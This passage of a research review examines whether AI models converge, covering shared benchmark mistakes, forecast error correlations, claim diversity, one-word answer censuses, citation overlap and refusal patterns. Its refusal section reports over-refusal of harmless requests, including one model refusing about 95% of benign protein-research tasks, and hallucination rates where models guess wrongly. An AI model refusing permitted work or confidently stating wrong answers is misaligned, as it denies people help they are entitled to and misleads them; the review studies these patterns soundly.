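| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The expected rates allow for models' preferences among the letters A to D. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the order of the options. Two models that both avoid D will match more often than random choice predicts. Ding therefore ran a permutation test, which randomly reassigns each model's wrong letters to questions. The actual match rates were about twice those in the permutation test.

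On the shared mistakes, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 84% to 93% of tries on average, and the Claude models did so in 70% to 87%. Asking the same model again would therefore rarely have exposed the error.

The samples are very small, and the result for Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. The three comparisons are also not independent, because they all use the same GPT-4.1 answers and the three models compared with it come from one company. The permutation test can't rule out faults in particular questions. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, including one where the official answer is B and every model chose D. Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer.

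### Errors in forecasts

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The mean error correlation between pairs of models was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models are barely more informative than one.

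This comparison is misleading. Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper instead of measuring it on the same questions. More importantly, every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. A "yes" pushes all the errors down and a "no" pushes them all up, so they correlate even if the forecasters reason independently.

An extreme example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people forecast each one by independently writing down a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and the random numbers add 0.083 to each. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75, almost as high as the chatbots'.

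Chatbots do better than random numbers, so a fairer baseline assumes some skill. The three models had a mean squared error of about 0.175. If half of the events happen, well-calibrated forecasters with that score would give an average probability of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't. Any two of these forecasters would therefore miss by an average of 0.35 in the same direction, which accounts for 0.35² = 0.1225 of the total error variance of 0.175. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.1225 / 0.175 = 0.70 without any other link between them.

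The baseline also depends on the forecasters' accuracy. The combined human forecast on Metaculus had a squared error of 0.084, and the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.34 for two independent forecasters with that accuracy. People's forecasts could therefore correlate less than chatbots' forecasts just because people forecast better. These baselines are approximate, partly because the models overestimated the chance of "yes". A better test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, for both chatbots and individual people. Until someone does this, 0.77 is weak evidence that chatbots converge more than people do.

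### Tempting options, faulty questions and training data

Kim and colleagues' random-choice baseline is too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others, as good test writers intend. Two models would come close to Helm's 60% agreement if each, when wrong, independently chose the same tempting option 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two (0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59). People might choose that option just as often. People's wrong answers to the same questions would be a better baseline, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Ding collected them.

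Questions with wrong official answers can also make models appear to share mistakes, and this effect grows as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the official answer to 20 of them is wrong. Two models answer those 20 correctly, so both are marked wrong. On the other 980, they make independent mistakes and choose wrong options at random. If each model misses 30% of the 980, the two give the same answer on 46% of all the questions where both are marked wrong. If each misses only 5%, they give the same answer on 93% of them. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors on the two leaderboards, though the size of the effect depends on how many of their questions are faulty.

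The Colombian law test shows that both causes occur. On two of its ten hardest questions, the correct answer was "both" or "none", but the models picked a specific option. Two other questions referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues found these faults even though experts had reviewed every question. The ten hardest questions are not typical of the test, but they are the kind that many models miss together.

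Preferences for certain letters seem to be a smaller cause. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that they were the largest pattern after overall skill in the errors of 24 models, but the pattern depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Some shared errors can't come from a faulty answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, both also accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. These are real shared errors, but they show a shared failure to reject claims more than a shared false belief.

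Shared training data may also cause models to make the same mistakes, though none of these studies isolates its effect. Spiro found that the models most overestimated the chance of "yes" on largely the same subjects as Metaculus users had before ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.87, as one might expect if the models had learned the bias from human writing, but it is based on only five subjects.

### Shared mistakes and similar open-ended answers

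In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether chatbots that give similar open-ended answers also make the same mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts, then gave the same models ten scored tests. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong.

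Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong options by using the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to each question. If many models chose the same wrong option, the expected rate of agreement rises. But this also hides mistakes that all chatbots tend to make, so the baseline can be used to identify pairs that are unusually alike, but not to measure how alike chatbots are in general.

Embedding similarity, the measure behind most claims that chatbots converge, was almost no guide to which of the tested models would make the same factual mistakes. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the embedding distance between two models' open-ended answers had a correlation of −0.02 with their shared errors (95% interval −0.11 to 0.07). A measure based on file compression did slightly better, but only after a correction. Two texts compress well together if they contain similar sequences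 of characters, but the result also depends on their length and on how often each character occurs. The researchers estimated the effect of these two factors by shuffling the characters within each answer, then removed it. By the corrected measure, pairs of models whose answers differed more shared somewhat fewer mistakes (a correlation of −0.15). Without the correction, pairs whose answers compressed less well together shared slightly more mistakes.

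## Counts of the distinct claims chatbots make

Exam questions can show whether two chatbots make the same mistake, but not which facts each one mentions in response to an open-ended request. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues split chatbots' answers into single claims about the world and counted how many different claims each model made. The count largely ignores tone, layout and wording, so it measures factual content more directly than a similarity score for whole answers.

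### Splitting and grouping claims

Wright and colleagues began with request templates written by people, such as "write me an essay about" a topic. They removed templates that asked for fiction, outlines or reading lists and used 200 of the rest for every topic. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split each answer into single claims, three sentences at a time.

Next, a smaller model grouped claims that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Wall came down in 1989" go into one group. "The Wall fell on 9 November 1989" entails both, but neither entails the exact date, so it starts a new group. Embedding similarity can miss a contradiction, so Wright and colleagues used it only to pick the six most likely matches for each claim. The smaller model then checked those matches.

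The result for each model and topic is the effective number of claims. Suppose two models each make ten claims about the Berlin Wall.

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall fell in 1989 | 4 | 3 |
| It separated East Berlin from West Berlin | 3 | 2 |
| East Germany began building it in 1961 | 2 | 1 |
| It stood for 28 years | 1 | 0 |
| Four other claims, made once each | 0 | 4 |
| **Effective number** | 3.6 | 6.3 |
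| **Estimated coverage** | 92% | 52% |

Coverage is the estimated chance that a model's next claim will fall into a group already seen. With *n* claims, *f*₁ groups that contain one claim and *f*₂ groups that contain two, the estimate is:

coverage = 1 − (*f*₁ / *n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

Model B has five groups of one and one group of two, which gives a coverage of 1 − 0.5 × 45/47 = 0.52. Almost half of its next claims would be new, so a sample of ten claims understates Model B's variety far more than Model A's. Wright and colleagues correct for this by randomly dropping claims from each model's sample until all the samples have the same coverage. Model A reaches 52% with about three claims, so its effective number falls to 3 at most and the gap between the two models widens.

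The grouping is imperfect. Wright and colleagues used a language model, which they had checked against human ratings, to assess it. The model gave the groups 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together, and judged that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it examined should have been in a group. Leftover duplicates raise the effective number, so comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute figures.

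### The range of claims within each model

The study covers 27 models from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. It includes no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025. The 155 topics include general ones, such as democracy and plastic waste, and people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieval, where software finds relevant passages on web pages and adds them to the request. This produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, Wright and colleagues extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic.

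Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, whose effective number of distinct claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues found that whole answers from different companies have become more alike. The two findings are compatible because each model can cover a wider range of claims while the ranges of different models become more similar. When Wright and colleagues scored the same answers by embedding similarity, most of the increase in diversity over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size.

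Web search remained more diverse than any model. Its average effective number was 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because Wright and colleagues did not cut the search sample when its coverage was already below that of every model. But this compares one model with the people who wrote 40 web pages. A person who consulted several chatbots might find as many different claims as through search, or the same ones repeatedly.

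Retrieval raised the effective number of distinct claims by about 657, from a baseline of 940. The gain varied by country and was larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). Topics from the United States were among those that gained most, perhaps because Wright and colleagues ran the searches from there.

Larger models produced less diverse claims. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. Small models may also score higher because they make more errors. The method doesn't check whether claims are true, so each new false claim counts as variety.

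For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia also covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Outright errors were therefore rare for this model, but the unsettled claims could be either obscure facts or inventions. Smaller models might do worse.

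### English and local-language knowledge

Wright and colleagues also tested whose knowledge the models reproduce. For eight countries, they compared claims the models made from memory with the English Wikipedia article on each topic and the article in the local language. The effective number of matched claims was significantly higher for the English articles in five of the eight countries and significantly higher for the local-language articles in none. Topics from the United States had more matched claims than those from any other country.

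All the requests were in English, so the result describes what an English-speaking user receives. A model might draw on more local knowledge when asked in Korean or Portuguese. Longer English articles could also explain part of the gap, since they contain more claims to match.

The language of a request affects which facts a model gives. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1-mini for facts about ancient Babylon, following up on each new name it mentioned. Changing the language altered the results more than changing the temperature or the starting name.

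### Pooling claims from different models

Wright and colleagues' study measures the range of claims within each model but doesn't show how far two models' claims overlap, which is its main limitation for the question of convergence.

We would get that figure by pooling the models' claims and dividing the pool's effective number by a single model's. In the Berlin Wall example, the 20 pooled claims have an effective number of 5.7, against 4.7 for a single model (the exponential of the two models' average entropy). The ratio is 1.2, close to the minimum of 1, even though five of the eight different claims were each made by only one model. It is this low because the effective number gives more weight to common claims, and the models share the three most common ones. Even two samples from the same model would differ somewhat by chance, so the ratio needs a baseline, such as the ratio found by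 splitting one model's claims in half and treating the halves as two models.

The data for this exist, because Wright and colleagues grouped claims from all their models together to show the most common ones on four topics. Those claims were general statements. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) already treats diversity as a property of a whole set of models and describes the same effective-number formula as a way to measure it.

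### A few familiar answers

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) report pooled counts for a simpler task, in which each answer is about one person. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, about well-known people in six professions. The requests called for answers in six formats, such as a short article, a poem or just a name. Each model answered each of the 36 requests 100 times.

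Llama 4 Scout wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a well-known physicist. Across all models and formats, the answers named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list (6%), 121 of 4,983 composers (2%) and 77 of 316 women philosophers (24%). These percentages are hard to interpret because the lists include many people who are not well known and the study has no human answers for comparison.

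Asking the same models in different ways gives better evidence of narrowness. In ten separate tries at a request, a model named 2.9 different people on average. When the user stayed in one conversation and kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?", it named 8.2. The models could therefore produce many more valid answers than they normally gave. Raising the temperature made little difference. At both 1.0 and 1.5, examples from Gemini 3 had different titles and prose but were still about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

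Kirsten and colleagues also counted how many different valid names each model gave across all 36 requests, answering each request ten times, and how many all ten models gave together. The averages and ratios below are calculated from their counts.

| How the user asks | Names from one model, average | Names from all ten models | Pool ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate conversations | 54 | 227 | 4.2 |
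| One conversation, asking for a different person each time | 136 | 511 | 3.8 |
| One request for ten answers | 107 | 345 | 3.2 |
| Ten separate conversations, each listing earlier names to avoid | 130 | 275 | 2.1 |

With ten models, the last column would be 1 if all gave the same names and 10 if they gave equally many names and shared none. The second and fourth rows show that the range within each model is not enough to measure variety across models. Individual models gave about the same number of names whether the user listed names to avoid or simply asked for someone different, but together they gave almost twice as many different names in the second case. When given a list, the models tended to move on to the same less famous people.

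These counts treat a name that appears once the same as one that appears a hundred times. Answers were most concentrated on a few names when users asked in the ordinary way, so the ratio of 4.2 in the first row doesn't mean that the models differ most in that case. An effective number would give the repeated names more weight.

Kirsten and colleagues also asked the models to prove nine mathematical statements. The models converged on Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, giving no other in ten tries, although mathematicians have published at least 200. For Fermat's little theorem, a result about remainders after division by a prime, the choice of proof differed by company. Google's two Gemini models consistently used induction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o favoured a proof from Euler's theorem.

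### Choosing subjects without a prompt

Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each write an encyclopedia and choose its subjects. Each model started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on. Of all the different subjects among the first 120,000 from each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three encyclopedias. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models' knowledge diverges.

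That figure exaggerates the difference, because even the same model covers different subjects from one run to the next. In Giordano and Razniewski's experiment, two identical runs on ancient Babylon shared only 33% of the names that appeared in either. In the encyclopedia project, two different models shared 19% on average for the same topic. The gap between 33% and 19% is a fairer measure of how much the models differ, but it is rough because the two projects used different models and methods.

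Models that write about different subjects may still agree about the ones they share. In a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), all three models give 1962 as the founding year of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but their articles have different sections and fact boxes. Saeed and Razniewski point out that a model may still be able to state a detail that its article omits.

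### Sources cited by chatbots with web search

A chatbot with web search also chooses which pages to use, and several studies from 2026 show that competing services choose very different ones. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same commercial questions on one day. On average, two services shared 0.8% of the pages that either cited, and 2.7% of the websites. A single service's answer shared 33% of its pages with that service's answer from the day before. The sample, from a company that monitors chatbots' citations, covers only 15 questions about one type of marketing software.

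A larger audit found similarly little overlap. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted 26,266 different sources across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The counts for the four services add up to 27,264, so at most 998 sources, or 3.8%, came from more than one. Products from one company can also differ. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Gemini, ordinary Google results and AI Overviews, the summaries shown with Google's search results. Gemini and AI Overviews had the least similar sources of any pair. Sources differed much more between products than between two runs of the same product.

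Language seems to affect which websites AI search uses about as much as the company does. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Google's AI search in Chinese shared 3.4% of its websites with the English version and 3.2% with the Chinese search company Baidu. These figures compare complete lists of websites, with no baseline for chance overlap.

Services that cite different websites may still favour the same kinds of site. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sources cited for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's ordinary results but about 1% to 11% of the sources cited by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. All four relied mainly on independent media and companies' own websites.

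Different sources also don't guarantee different claims, since many websites repeat the same facts. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the ranked lists in repeated ChatGPT answers, using a score that gives the top places more weight and equals 1 for identical lists. When two answers came from the same search query, the average score was 0.82 if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones, so the choice of websites had little effect on what ChatGPT listed. Grouping the claims in answers from several services would show whether the same is true across companies.

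## Forced choices, refusals and hedges

Chatbots that state different facts may still share standard answers. These include stock examples, such as the river as a metaphor for time, and cautious replies, such as a refusal or advice to see a doctor. The stock examples are easier to measure, because a researcher can ask for a single word and count exact matches.

### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) told 105 models to reply in one word to each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", "Name a tool" and "Pick a word". Most models received each request eight times, in separate conversations. The results below come from the October version of the census. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 requests.

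For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. Oak and hammer each made up 95% of the replies to their requests, and rose and carrot each made up 92%. For the median request, the most common answer made up 58%. Models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 46% of the time, even though any English word was allowed. The 87 models from major companies were at least as concentrated as the whole group, so small or unusual models did not cause the pattern.

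The models' favourite answers averaged 63% of replies, and Parikh found that a preference for common words explains little of this. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in English text, the average would have been 12%.

Parikh also compared the models with US students from an older study, who had listed members of categories such as fruit and trees. Parikh used the first item on each list. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. Only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree. The models rarely gave some answers that were popular with students. For example, 14% of students listed orange as their first fruit, but the models named it 3 times in 828. The largest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own and the models spread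 their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. The comparison is inexact because the students were starting a list, while the models gave a single word. The students were also a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably vary more.

These percentages reflect both how often each model repeats itself and how often different models agree. To separate the two, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Different models therefore often share the same favourite answer.

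### Which models conform

The census scores each model by its answer-choice surprisal, a measure of how unusual its answers are among those of all the other models. If the other models gave *N* answers to a request, and *k* of them match the answer in question, then:

surprisal = −log₂ [(*k* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

*V* is the number of different answers to that request. Adding 1 to *k* keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other models named 12 kinds of tree in 832 answers, including 790 oaks and 25 maples. "Oak" scores −log₂(791/844), or 0.09 bits. "Maple" scores 5.0 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average across its answers. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

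Microsoft's Phi-4 conformed least, at 5.30 bits, followed by Hermes 4 70B at 3.68 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 3.23. Claude Opus 4.5 conformed most, at 1.00, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.12 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1.13.

A high score can mean that a model has unusual favourites or only that its answers vary a lot. Phi-4 gave about five different answers in eight tries, while Opus 4.5 gave little more than one. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model give its most likely answer, Phi-4's score fell to 3.32 bits. Claude Fable 5, which scored 1.76 bits, has a few unusual but stable favourites. It chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit on all eight tries. Models gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. Across 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, the average score was 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

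Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. When asked for "an unusual fruit", the earlier group of 44 models named durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. Kirsten and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave models a list of famous people to avoid.

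The census only partly supports Patel and colleagues' finding that models from different companies have become more alike. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models conformed more than earlier ones, but several of the newest Claude models conformed less than their predecessors. Parikh found no clear trend across six model families when comparing only models of similar size.

One-word answers rule out any effect of tone and layout, but they show only a model's first choice. A chatbot that always names oak might still list twenty trees if asked. The wording of the request also affects the answers. "Name a gemstone" divided the models between diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and others, while a request for "a precious stone" raised diamond to 88%. Removing the one-word limit had less effect. Oak kept about the same share, although the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent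 van Gogh, whose full name is harder to fit into one word.

### Answers for software

Software that uses a chatbot often needs the answer in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so a program can find it. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated the July census and changed only the last instruction, from "one word only" to a request for JSON.

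The answers became more alike. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 requests, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer became about 16% more likely among the other models' answers. The models that had given the least common answers changed most. DeepSeek-V3.2's average surprisal fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by only 0.16. Only six models changed by more than chance could easily explain, and all six moved towards the common answers.

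Each model's own answers were almost as varied in JSON as in ordinary chat. The number of different answers was 39% of the number of tries in JSON and 42% in chat, so the format mainly made different models' answers more alike. The group's most common answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 requests, but some individual models' most common answers changed completely. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in chat but chose it every time in JSON. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both chose mango on all 20 tries in chat. In JSON, Terra switched to apple, while Fable 5 still chose mango 19 times out of 20.

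XML, which also labels the data, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects the main cause is that companies train models to pass answers to other software in JSON and XML. But all four data formats increased the share of "serendipity", so examples of those formats in the text models first learned from may contribute too. Parikh tried only one wording for each format, and a different wording might change the size of the effect.

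### Refusal rates and shared refusals

Studies of cautious replies usually report how often each model refuses, but two models with equal refusal rates may refuse different requests. In a test with ten requests, for example, each model could refuse five without any overlap.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | answers | refuses |
| 2 | refuses | answers | refuses |
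| 3 | answers | refuses | answers |
| 4 | answers | refuses | answers |
| 5 to 10 | answers | answers | answers |
| **Refusal rate** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Refusals shared with A** | – | none | all |

Overall agreement is also misleading. A and B share no refusals, but they agree on six of the ten requests because both answer those six. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the refusal rates. If two models independently refused 20% of requests, about a fifth of each model's refusals would be shared with the other.

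Two models' refusal rates limit how much their refusals can overlap. If the models refuse shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the requests, the share that both refuse can't exceed the smaller of the two or fall below *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1. Two rates of 20% therefore allow any overlap from none to complete, while two rates of 77% require an overlap of at least 54% of the requests. With rates of 95% and 1%, the models respond differently to at least 94% of the requests.

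Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, measured how much models' refusals overlap, using about 1,100 requests that look harmful but that people had judged safe to answer in the right context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused.

Chance alone would produce much of the overlap in both figures. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the requests, so by chance it would also have refused more than half of the requests Claude refused. The two percentages imply that Claude refused about 87% as many requests as GPT-4.5 (0.67 / 0.77), or more than 43% of the total, which is the chance level for the 67%. The overlap therefore exceeds chance by at most 27 percentage points. Part of that excess may arise because the most alarming requests draw refusals from many models.

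The requests were also unusually likely to draw refusals. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four test models had refused. On average, eight models refused about 41% of the final set, compared with 6% of an older collection called OR-Bench. Refusal rates on the new set ranged from 18% for Mistral 7B to 84% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 58%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

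Newer models differ at least as much. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research, five times each. The requests came in sets of three, which described the same task with different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or other tightly controlled protein. Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused less than 1% of the time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused about 95% of the time. The other three therefore refused almost none of the requests that Kimi refused.

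The models agreed more when the danger was plain. On a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests, eight models from five companies refused at least 95% of the time, so they nearly always refused the same ones. Three other models, however, refused only one of 75 attempts. Kimi K2.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20 both refused the openly harmful requests every time, but they differed on the harmless proteins. Kimi's overall rate implies that it refused those more than 80% of the time, while Grok can have refused at most about 21%.

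A refusal can come from a content filter rather than the model. A filter produced every refusal recorded for Anthropic's four models on the openly harmful requests. Chatbots behind the same filter will refuse the same requests even if their underlying models would have responded differently.

High refusal rates also limit what *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can show about convergence. The study gave 16 models the same 200 harmful requests. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime, so their refusals were almost certain to overlap. They declined only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, which left much more room for two models to refuse different requests.

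Trying a request once usually gives a fair picture of whether a model will refuse it, which is not true of open-ended answers. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that, for almost every request, each model either refused most of the time or rarely refused. At most one request per model was refused 40% to 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 was less consistent than the other models.

### Refusals, hedges, both-sides replies and referrals

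Overlap also depends on what counts as a refusal. For example, if a user asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant now that their symptoms have gone, a chatbot could respond cautiously in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | Possible wording | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't advise on that." | No answer |
| Hedge | "Probably not yet, but it depends on your history." | An answer with a stated doubt |
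| Both sides | "Stopping may end the side effects, while continuing lowers the risk of relapse." | Reasons for each choice, but no recommendation |
| Referral | "Ask the doctor who prescribed it." | A place to get an answer |

Two chatbots could both be cautious without giving the same standard answer, and one reply can combine several kinds of caution. Weidener and colleagues separated some of these kinds. Across all their models, 53% of replies gave full help and 16% gave partial help, leaving something out and adding caveats. Another 29% refused directly, and 1% refused indirectly, by dodging the task or answering a changed version of it. The refusal rate is therefore 30%, or 46% if partial help counts as refusal. They recorded referrals to a professional separately, as one of 16 reasons for a cautious reply.

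Companies differ in how often their models mix caution with help. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Claude and GPT models often declined one part of a request and offered another, while Llama models tended to refuse or comply completely. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested four models on requests for arguments that contain rhetorical fallacies. Claude undermined the argument with disclaimers in about a quarter of its replies, and a simple count of refusals would miss these. The other three models nearly always refused or complied. Two of the four refused most requests, and some of the same things triggered their refusals, while the other two almost never refused.

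The reasons models give for refusing also vary. Li and colleagues found that in 70% of refusals the model called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and in 23% it gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it went on to provide a safer alternative. Models expressed more sympathy when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm than on other subjects, but they still described the request as wrong in about 40% of those refusals. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels and agreed well with people on most of them, but less well on whether a reply had supplied an alternative.

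OpenAI's and Anthropic's early 2024 models apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and their early 2026 models did so in 4% or fewer. This shared change in manner doesn't show that the two companies' models now refuse the same requests.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models in nine situations where users pressed the model to give way. Newer models held their position more often than older ones, but how they did so differed by company. Some companies' models more often named the user's feelings, while others more often gave a warning or offered an alternative.

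None of these classifications has a category for both-sides replies. Under Weidener and colleagues' scheme, a both-sides reply to a user who wanted a recommendation could count as partial help or as an indirect refusal. The refusal figures therefore can't show whether chatbots give both sides on the same questions. Even if they do, those replies could lean in different political directions.

### Admitting ignorance

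Chatbots also need a standard answer for questions they can't answer correctly. They can admit that they don't know, or guess. To measure this, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compiled 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Many tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can only help. Artificial Analysis (2025) therefore chose a main score that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

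hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and admits ignorance 16 times, while the second gives 2 wrong answers and admits ignorance 38 times. The models are equally accurate, but when they don't answer correctly, the first usually gives a wrong answer (60% of the time) and the second usually admits ignorance, giving a wrong answer only 5% of the time.

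Real models differ by about as much. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is about 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. If both models' rates also held on the questions that both failed, then on at least 53% of those questions one model would give a wrong answer and the other would not.

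The rate can also differ a lot between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Those figures are from September, before the questions were revised, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

A model may have learned a false claim and repeat it consistently, so not every wrong answer is a guess in the ordinary sense. The rate is also a poor measure of how often users receive wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 had a high rate but was wrong on only about one question in eight, because it answered most of them correctly.

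## Questionnaires and dilemmas that probe values

A chatbot's values show most clearly when it has to choose between two good things. Researchers probe these values with questionnaires, in which a model rates statements about what matters in life, and with dilemmas, in which it chooses what to do. They usually condense the answers into a value profile, a list of scores for how strongly the model favoured each value. Two models with matching profiles can still choose differently, so how researchers compute and compare profiles affects what they can conclude.

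### Ten basic values and how to score them

Many studies use ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 as common to nearly all cultures.

| Value | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Power | status and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | personal success |
| Hedonism | pleasure |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty |
| Self-direction | independent thought and choice |
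| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
| Tradition | customs and religion |
| Conformity | restraint, so as not to upset others or break rules |
| Security | safety and stability |

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) scored these values in two ways. The first was a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits, which the respondent rates from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). The score for a value is the average rating of its portraits minus the respondent's average over all 40, which corrects for respondents who rate everything highly. Someone who averages 4.0 overall and 5.2 on the benevolence portraits scores +1.2 for benevolence.

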